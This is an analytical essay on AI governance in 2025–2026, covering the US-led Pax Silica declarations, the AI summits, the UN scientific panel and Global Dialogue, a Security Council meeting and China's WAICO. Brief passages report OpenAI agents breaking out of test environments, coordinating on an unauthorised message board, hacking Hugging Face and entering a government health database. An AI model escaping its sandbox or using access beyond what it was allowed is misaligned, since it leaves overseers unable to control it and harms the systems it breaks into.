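Pax Silica is the largest American attempt to organise allies around the physical inputs to AI. Seven countries founded it in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Government, 2025) describes reliable supply chains as essential to the countries' shared economic security.

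The initiative has produced three declarations with different signatories, so it is misleading to describe it as a single club. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, gives the August totals for the first two.

| Declaration | Opened | Subject | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Secure supply chains for AI | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 |
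| Declaration on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | Policies to promote AI growth and investment | 35 by August 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure | 10 |

At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should see AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, as Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports. He described the initiative as an "action platform" and said it was not another international bureaucracy. The summit also brought new signatories to the founding text, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

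Helberg's emphasis on opportunity may have made it easier to sign up governments that would have refused a list of forbidden exports. It also left them with few duties, since a country could join by endorsing growth, investment and trusted technology, which most governments already favour.

The European Union joined on the same day. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European businesses. The Commission had wanted member states to join as a group, but Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France, the most vocal sceptic, described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe and contrary to the goal of European sovereignty.

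The EU's terms for joining show that it was worried about its access to advanced chips. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that the Commission took part on the understanding that an August 2025 joint statement with the United States guaranteed this access. The Commission planned to ask Washington to confirm that the access would be free of export restrictions. It also noted that the declaration was not legally binding and did not limit the EU's freedom to make its own rules.

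The Commission looked to a separate bilateral statement, rather than membership of Pax Silica, for a guarantee of access to chips, and wanted the United States to repeat that guarantee. It signed 13 days after the American order, while Fable 5 was still unavailable in Europe.

### From principles to a baseline

The third declaration was an attempt to get more from a smaller group. The signatories met in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, and early reports gave different counts of them. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), following the Financial Times, reported the United States and eight others. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department's release names ten countries. Since the department convened the meeting, its list should be authoritative. The ten are the seven founders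 plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing abilities that would give a hostile actor a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure means the systems that AI supply chains run on, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against undue access to either.

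The declaration proposes five working groups, on

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI across important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself.

The State Department described the result as a working partnership with "a common baseline and a path to act on it". But the signatories so far have no shared list of controlled technologies and no binding system of joint export restrictions, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Two governments could apply the same definition of "sensitive technology" to the same machine tool and reach opposite decisions about selling it to China.

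For now, the declaration mostly commits its members to talk. That may change if the working groups agree on particular items. If the security group named a class of chipmaking equipment and every member began to require a licence for it, firms in those countries would lose sales, and the arrangement would have real depth.

No EU country was among the first ten signatories, so the group did not include the Dutch government, which has authority over ASML. The Financial Times expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign within days. It also reported that some EU members thought the American rules were too broad and feared losing control over their own technology policy.

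Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not mention China, although it refers to economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised transfers of technology. Chinese commentators still saw it as aimed at their country, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle".

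### Money and cargo

Most of the club goods that Pax Silica itself would provide are still only planned, so members cannot yet exclude outsiders from them. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. The announcement did not release any money, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would be small for an industry in which a single advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion.

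The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a platform that would speed up shipments of valuable AI supplies, starting in Panama. Helberg announced it at the June summit. In August the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same system under the name Silicon Highway, giving bidders eight days to apply and capping each award at $50 million.

The system would combine a shipment's cargo manifest, customs declaration and commercial records, and use cryptography to confirm that the shipment matches its papers. An AI model would then estimate the risk. Customs officers could wave through goods from trusted shippers and spend their time on the rest, but they would still decide on individual shipments under national law.

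If the trusted-shipper system works, it would be a club good, because a trusted company's chips would clear a port faster than a competitor's. It would also give whoever runs the list of trusted shippers power that is easy to overlook. A company that the system wrongly marks as risky needs a way to find out and appeal, but the State Department's published guidance does not settle how that would work.

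The official project listing estimates total funding at $0, although the department had spoken of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times says the discrepancy needs an explanation but does not treat it as proof that the money is missing. As of 17 November, it could not verify that anyone had won an award or started work.

US chip licences matter much more to allies than these projects do. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator in an allied country may therefore need American permission for the chips it uses to serve Chinese customers.

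### When allies doubt their own access

An ally that relies on American models and chips has to weigh their quality against the chance of losing them. Let *V* be the value of full access over the next few years, *p* the probability that it lasts, *c* the cost of the coalition's conditions, and *W* the value of the ally's best alternative. Relying on the coalition makes sense if

*pV* − *c* > *W*.

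An ally's choice between the coalition and its best alternative can be sensitive to how sure it is of keeping access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 100, the alternative is worth 60, and meeting the coalition's conditions subtracts 20 whether or not access continues. If the ally is certain of its access, the coalition is worth 80, well above the alternative. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing access, the coalition is worth 55 and the alternative is better. The ally would have to be more than 80% sure of keeping access to prefer the coalition, or more than 90% sure if the alternative were worth 70.

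The order of 12 June lowered *p* for every ally at once. It took effect within hours, without a published standard. President Trump also attacked Anthropic on social media as a "radical left" and "woke" company, according to The National. Allies could not easily tell how much of the decision came from a security finding and how much from an American domestic quarrel over which they have no influence.

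The formula leaves out the damage from a sudden stop. A bank that has built its fraud checks around Fable 5 could be left worse off than before it adopted the model if it suddenly loses access, because it may have retired the old system and moved the staff who ran it. This gives careful organisations a reason to keep a second supplier even when they think a suspension is unlikely.

One alternative is for allies to build their own models. Merz's remark that Europe had to catch up suggests this approach, and the EU has started initiatives to increase its AI investment. Owning more computing power would also make Europe harder to cut off, as Europe 2031 argues. But European developers are well behind the American leaders, so allies that relied on European models would have to accept weaker ones for some years.

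Chinese models are available sooner. At the end of June, Axios described China as moving closer to a competitor for Mythos while continuing to release open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, and once a ministry has done so, no foreign government can switch the model off remotely. The ministry does take on other risks, such as hidden flaws or political bias in the model's answers.

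This protection is incomplete, because an open-weight model still needs chips to run on. A European agency that used a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware would be safe from a repeat of the Anthropic order, but it would depend on American export policy for more hardware. Chips that are already installed keep working, so hardware is a more dependable benefit than a model that a company serves over the internet, and it gives Washington less leverage once it has been delivered.

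Allies' actions since June only partly support the idea that fear of a cut-off drives them away. At Évian, European leaders responded to the order by asking for more American technology. The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force, and ten countries signed the stricter declaration in November. In the short run, dependence seems to have drawn allies closer to Washington, since those with no equal substitute had the most to lose from staying outside the coalition.

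But the allies also began to protect themselves. The Commission wanted Washington to confirm its promise on chips, and France resisted the American pact in the summer and hosted a separate agreement in the autumn. An ally can stay in the coalition, sign every declaration and buy American models while also funding a domestic developer as a hedge. This spending gradually reduces what Washington can ask for in return for access.

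The United States could make its promise more believable by exempting named allies from orders like the one in June, publishing the test results that would lead to a suspension, or giving allied governments notice before it acts. Each step would also reduce its freedom to respond to a newly discovered danger. If a jailbreak did let ordinary users carry out serious cyberattacks, an exemption for allied countries would leave the model available to millions of unvetted people. Notice would be easier to give, at least to governments whose own testers had already examined the model.

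## Forums open to every state

The United States can reward its allies because it can exclude other countries. A forum open to every state lacks that leverage and needs terms that the United States, China and the many countries with no frontier AI developers will all accept. Since 2023, governments have sought such terms at a series of AI summits and at the United Nations.

Only the UN forums are strictly universal, because the host of a summit decides whom to invite. The summits have become more inclusive, though. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) counts about 100 participants from 30 mostly advanced countries at the first summit, in Britain, and more than 1,000 from over 100 countries at the third, in Paris.

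### Who signed at the AI summits

The United States and China have signed the same summit declaration only twice, at the first summit and the most recent one.

| Summit text | States on the official list | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Yes | No | Yes |
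| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Union joined all five texts. Published signatory counts vary because some include international organisations and some countries signed late. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley text almost a year after its release.

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in the words of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each country responded with its own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". Neither the United States nor China had to change a law or show anyone a model, which must have made it easier for both to agree.

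Leaders and ministers issued separate texts at the Seoul summit, and both appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In their text, the leaders of ten countries called for protecting "democratic values" and set out a plan for a network of safety institutes, which became NAAIMES.

The ministers' statement was more specific about the dangers. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help non-state groups make biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

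Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not on the list of signatories. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended without joining the agreement. In its account of the summit, the British government gave no reason for China's absence from the list. The list is otherwise close to the Bletchley one, though Brazil and Ireland are also missing and Mexico and New Zealand are new.

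The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed and the United States and Britain did not. The statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul but set no risk thresholds and did not mention the ministers' plan to propose some.

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, Reuters reported, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the British government also complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance. The two governments may have had different objections, since the Trump administration would soon reject the whole idea of global governance.

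New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). All three governments endorsed its declaration. The official list published with the text has 89 endorsers: 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The total soon rose to 91, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026).

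The declaration commits its endorsers to very little. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects and several sets of guiding principles, nearly all of which the declaration describes as voluntary. A passage on secure AI favours voluntary measures led by industry. The words "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the text.

The same American administration rejected the Paris statement and accepted the New Delhi one a year later, so a change of president cannot explain the difference. The content of the texts might. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to two new UN bodies on AI, while the New Delhi declaration mentions neither body and stresses national sovereignty. Diplomatic ties with each host could also have mattered, and two summits are too few to settle the question.

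### From two resolutions to two institutions

The UN bodies grew out of a period when the United States and China both wanted the General Assembly to act. The United States drafted the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI and was adopted on 21 March 2024. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, Kariuki, later credited American leadership for that resolution. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a second one, led by China, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

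Each power supported the other's resolution. Neither resolution is legally binding, but the UN has divided its work on AI between their two subjects ever since.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the United States did not formally oppose it at that stage. The Assembly limited both bodies to civilian uses of AI, so neither covers the autonomous weapons that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly asked states to control.

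The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out the rules for choosing the panel. The secretary-general issues an open call and recommends 40 people for their expertise, balanced by region and gender. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The Assembly then appoints the members for three years, in a personal capacity rather than as delegates of their governments.

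More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them before Guterres chose, according to the Inquirer. The process limits any one government's influence but does not remove it, since governments can nominate candidates and the Assembly makes the final decision. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments because it objected to the expert Russia nominated, who it said had close links to state institutions.

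### The panel's first report

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

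The report contains no policy recommendations. The Assembly had asked for reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs argued that policy advice would politicise the panel's evidence, as Tanner and colleagues report. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule. Such a rule lets a government accept a finding about risk without accepting anyone's remedy, which matters in a body whose members disagree about whether to have global rules at all. But a reader who accepts every finding still has no shared proposal to act on.

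Annual reports are also slow for this subject. At the pace the panel estimates, the tasks that agents can complete would become three to eight times longer between reports. The panel can publish shorter briefs in the meantime, and in September it used one to describe a serious incident. Autonomous agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

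### Why Washington objects

The United States had turned against the panel by the time the Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026. The American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay cast the other vote against. America's European allies voted yes, Newsday reports.

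The United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over anyone and cannot even recommend a policy, so this objection makes more sense as a worry about what might come next. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expressed that worry in September, when he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

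The objection also fits American commercial strategy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Trump administration wants to set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology. International rules could slow that adoption. According to CSIS, China is also acting out of self-interest, because it sees UN-based governance as a way to reduce the American lead and win influence among developing countries.

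Less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, the US government again rejected a global framework. Jacob Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, instead proposed "innovation sovereignty," meaning partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still went to Geneva, but it sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

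### Geneva, and the split over capacity and safety

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Under the Assembly's rules, the Dialogue can meet for no more than two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend along with governments. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. At the end of each session, its two co-chairs write a summary. In 2026 the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

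Six months of consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. The contributors chose to take part, so their submissions aren't a survey of world opinion, and a government that ranks capacity-building first may still care about safety. But governments' priorities matter most because governments negotiate the texts.

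That order makes sense given where companies build AI. Outside the United States and China, 191 countries share about a tenth of the world's large-scale computing power. For Senegal's government, a limit on frontier training runs would regulate an industry based in other countries, while a data centre or a team of trained officials would make a difference at home. Most UN members are closer to Senegal's position than to America's, and each has one vote.

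A universal agenda therefore tends to shift from restricting AI towards distributing it. The Assembly's instructions already tie the Dialogue to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides. Safety was one of four themes in Geneva, alongside the opportunities of AI, unequal access, and human rights and oversight. The shift also suits the two powers that a safety agreement would have to bind. China has urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which wins it support among developing countries without restricting Chinese developers. The United States prefers to talk about adoption, and can join a discussion about spreading AI much more easily than one about limiting it.

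Developing countries aren't solely responsible for weak safety language. Almost every rich democracy backed the New Delhi declaration, as did 25 of the 27 states whose ministers had promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds.

The two goals also overlap. A government with nobody able to test a model cannot enforce a safety rule against the model's developer, and the panel counts the capacity to govern AI as part of the divide between countries. In principle, countries without frontier models could support limits on those models in exchange for access and help with building capacity. The Assembly's resolution lists the two subjects separately and does not link them in this way.

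### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

Debate at the UN returned to AI safety on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, called a meeting on AI and international security. The Council has only 15 members, but it can make decisions that bind all 193 UN members, provided that none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, uses its veto.

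The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council's earlier discussions of AI were more general. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

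Bengio briefed the Council with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had hacked in July. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their requests. Bengio wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Altman also asked for fast incident reporting, and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to check what frontier models can do.

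These are requests for deep cooperation, and they came from people whose companies would bear some of the cost. Those companies could also benefit, because a common standard would apply to their competitors and one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged states to write rules together within the UN. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Kratsios said concern about control was no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards and planned to pursue them through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China but leaves out most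 UN members.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, says Russia's delegate argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. That approach would rule out common limits almost as firmly as the American position does, although Russia, unlike the United States, is rarely described as the obstacle.

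The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts even Xi Jinping's position with President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". China therefore appears to be the more willing partner, but its willingness is untested. As long as the United States refuses a binding agreement, China can support the idea without saying which limits it would accept on its own models.

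### Which texts changed behaviour

The Seoul summit had the clearest effect on companies. The day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 AI companies from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their frontier models promised to do so before the Paris summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which suggests that the promise affected at least when they published. Several other signatories missed the deadline. Each company also sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

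Governments did less to meet their own deadline. Their plan to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit had no visible result there. The leaders' plan to link their safety institutes succeeded, and it produced the joint tests that NAAIMES has run since. China had signed neither of these Seoul texts, so leaving it out was not enough by itself to make governments keep their promises.

Bletchley's main effects came more from the summit itself than from the declaration. The British government reported to Parliament that it had used the run-up to the summit to press leading companies to publish their safety policies, and had launched the first AI Safety Institute. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio. Britain could have done much of this alone, but the summit gave companies a deadline for having something to show, and it brought Chinese and American experts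 into the same scientific project.

Effects are harder to attribute to the later texts. In Paris, founding members launched a platform for AI in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. Both are voluntary and place no duty on developers. No government is publicly known to have changed a rule because of the New Delhi declaration or the UN panel's report, though the report was only five months old in December 2026.

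### The case for evidence and legitimacy

Supporters of the UN process think changed behaviour is too narrow a test at this stage. Guterres has argued that the panel's work lets all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. A small country cannot test a frontier model or hire a team to read the research. Without a public source, it has to rely on what companies and larger governments choose to tell it. CSIS makes a related argument about legitimacy, that the Dialogue's broad participation is an achievement in itself, even though American opposition makes meaningful rules unlikely soon.

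The claim about evidence has some support. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion among AI policy specialists, who saw forums converging on a common list of risks and partly credited the UN panel and Bengio's earlier report. Several thought the panel had helped widen the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. If they are right, the panel is counteracting the drift towards capacity-building that governments' own priorities create. But these were the impressions of a small, anonymous group, some of whom found the Geneva discussions abstract.

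At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. Rogue agents and the many new AI products could explain this increase even if the panel had no effect.

The February vote is the best evidence of the panel's legitimacy. China, a large group of developing countries and close American allies all backed the panel over Washington's open objection, even though many of the allies depended on American chips and models. Few other decisions about AI have had support from all of these governments. The vote shows that governments accept the panel as a source of evidence, but not that they would accept a limit on AI because its findings supported one, a choice no government has yet had to make.

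The Dialogue will probably face a harder test in 2027. Its next session is in New York in May, and that year's co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about their priorities. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel. The United States has no veto there, so a majority could keep both going over its objections, though without the support of the country where most of the world's AI computing power is located.

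## The World AI Cooperation Organization led by China

China voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 and five months later founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Any state may join WAICO, but in practice it is a bloc. China proposed it, hosts it and makes most of the offers associated with it, and no G7 country, including the United States, has signed.

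### From an initiative to a treaty

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which still underlies China's official position. In it, China argued that every country has an equal right to develop AI, opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: that states should keep sovereignty over how they use AI, and that AI should develop as a global public good under the UN.

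Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the US government published a plan for spreading American AI. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), the aim was open, inclusive and equitable AI development and governance. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other countries. The treaty was signed less than a year after it was proposed, which is quick, probably because governments give up so little by joining.

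WAICO is not a UN body, so it differs from what China supported in 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China has far more influence over an organisation it founded and hosts in Shanghai than over the General Assembly, where it has one vote in 193 and cannot choose the agenda.

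### What the agreement sets up

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. SESEC reports that the Council may create working groups and grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. The United States or the European Union could therefore follow the work as observers without joining.

The first of WAICO's three priorities is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that want AI applications with those that can supply them, and to encourage shared open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's work on AI and development.

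RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards to the list of WAICO's tasks. This may prove the most substantial task. If members adopted a common standard for connecting AI systems to public databases, and Chinese products already met it, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage in those countries for years. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards.

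The agreement's safety aims are general. According to the ministry's summary, they include steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC's summary lists reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI. Neither summary describes a duty to test a model, report an incident or hold back a dangerous system. Even the voluntary Paris Call is more specific, since under it developers promise to keep a way of shutting their models down.

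China does more about safety at home. Xi told the 2026 conference that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI controllable. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, participants in a Brookings Institution discussion on 23 July noted that Chinese AI law contains the risk categories used in the international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. Because the organisation is founded on national sovereignty, it is poorly suited to passing China's domestic rules on to other members.

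Neither the ministry nor SESEC gives a voting rule, a scale of financial contributions or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. These details will decide how much control China has. If the Council works by consensus, Lesotho could block a Chinese proposal. If votes follow contributions, China could dominate, much as it can in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also proposed and hosts. China has about a quarter of the votes there, enough to block the bank's most important decisions. Even with equal votes, a Secretariat that depended on Chinese money would have a strong reason to follow Chinese priorities.

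### Who signed

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July and eight more two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives both dates. SESEC lists all 37 by region, with Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
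| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The total had reached 38 by November, according to Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

None of the 37 is a Western state or a member of the EU or NATO, although two of them, Serbia and Georgia, are candidates to join the EU. Britain, France and Germany have joined a China-based organisation before, becoming founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 over American objections. Their absence this time suggests that AI is more sensitive than roads and power stations, or that relations with China have worsened since.

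India and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from the list of 37, although both belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. They instead signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration in November. The Shanghai conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments came without signing.

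A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share is lower in UN figures, at about two-fifths. WAICO's share of compute is much smaller. It is between 15%, China's own share, and 25%, the combined share of every country except the United States, according to the UN panel's figures. Most of this compute is in China, so a rule that bound only the other members would barely affect frontier AI.

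### China's offer to everyone else

China makes its case by contrasting itself with Washington. On 17 June 2026, while G7 leaders in Évian were discussing which "trusted partners" should have American models, the Chinese government held a launch in Beijing for a white paper on global governance. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the white paper's title as *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. The white paper covers much more than AI, criticising trade wars and stressing support for developing countries. Wang used the launch to invite every country to join the planned organisation.

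At the same event, an official from China's economic planning agency criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). The timing helped China's case because the US government had issued its order against Anthropic five days earlier, while anyone could download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

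*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists the specific offers Xi added in July. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries. It will also work with regional groups such as ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League to set up centres for applying AI, and help 30 countries use Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

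These are useful but small. Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year. If they all went to the other 36 countries on SESEC's list, each would receive about 28 a year, but China has offered them to developing countries in general.

As China Economic Review reports them, none of Xi's offers depends on joining WAICO. A country that has not signed can still send officials on a course, and its companies can download a Chinese model. For these benefits, then, the claim that China isn't building an exclusive club is fair. But because outsiders receive them too, they give WAICO little leverage over its members. If Zambia ignored a WAICO standard, China would have to withhold something else to put pressure on it.

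China does restrict other exports, and since 2025 it has required licences for several rare earths, including some that chipmakers and their suppliers need. Access to its models is also less secure than the official case implies, because companies decide whether to release them. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought China had done more to build other countries' capabilities through open models than through diplomatic commitments, but they also saw commercial pressure moving Chinese firms towards a mixed approach with staged releases. The published summaries of the WAICO agreement include no obligation for Chinese companies to keep publishing their best models.

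### Optics, commitments and the record since July

The participants described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They pointed to the small number of high-level signatories and the lack of Western ones. They also said few African countries had taken part, but ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and three more joined a week after the discussion. The criticism about commitments is stronger because it matches everything known about the agreement's content, though the participants made it only a week after the signing.

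UN Secretary-General António Guterres was much warmer toward WAICO. He attended the ceremony and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say in governing it.

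Guterres was speaking about representation, while the participants were judging what members had promised to do, so both could be right. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO gives Lesotho and Togo a formal place in an AI organisation. However, the UN already gives them a formal place, and it includes the United States. Guterres also had a diplomatic reason to be generous, because WAICO has promised to support UN work that the United States opposes.

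Most of WAICO's activity since July has concerned setting up the organisation. China's planning agency and foreign ministry met the signatories' representatives in Shanghai on 17 July to discuss governance, industrial projects and how to run WAICO, according to *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. China presented its experience and invited suggestions. The report mentions no joint project or decision.

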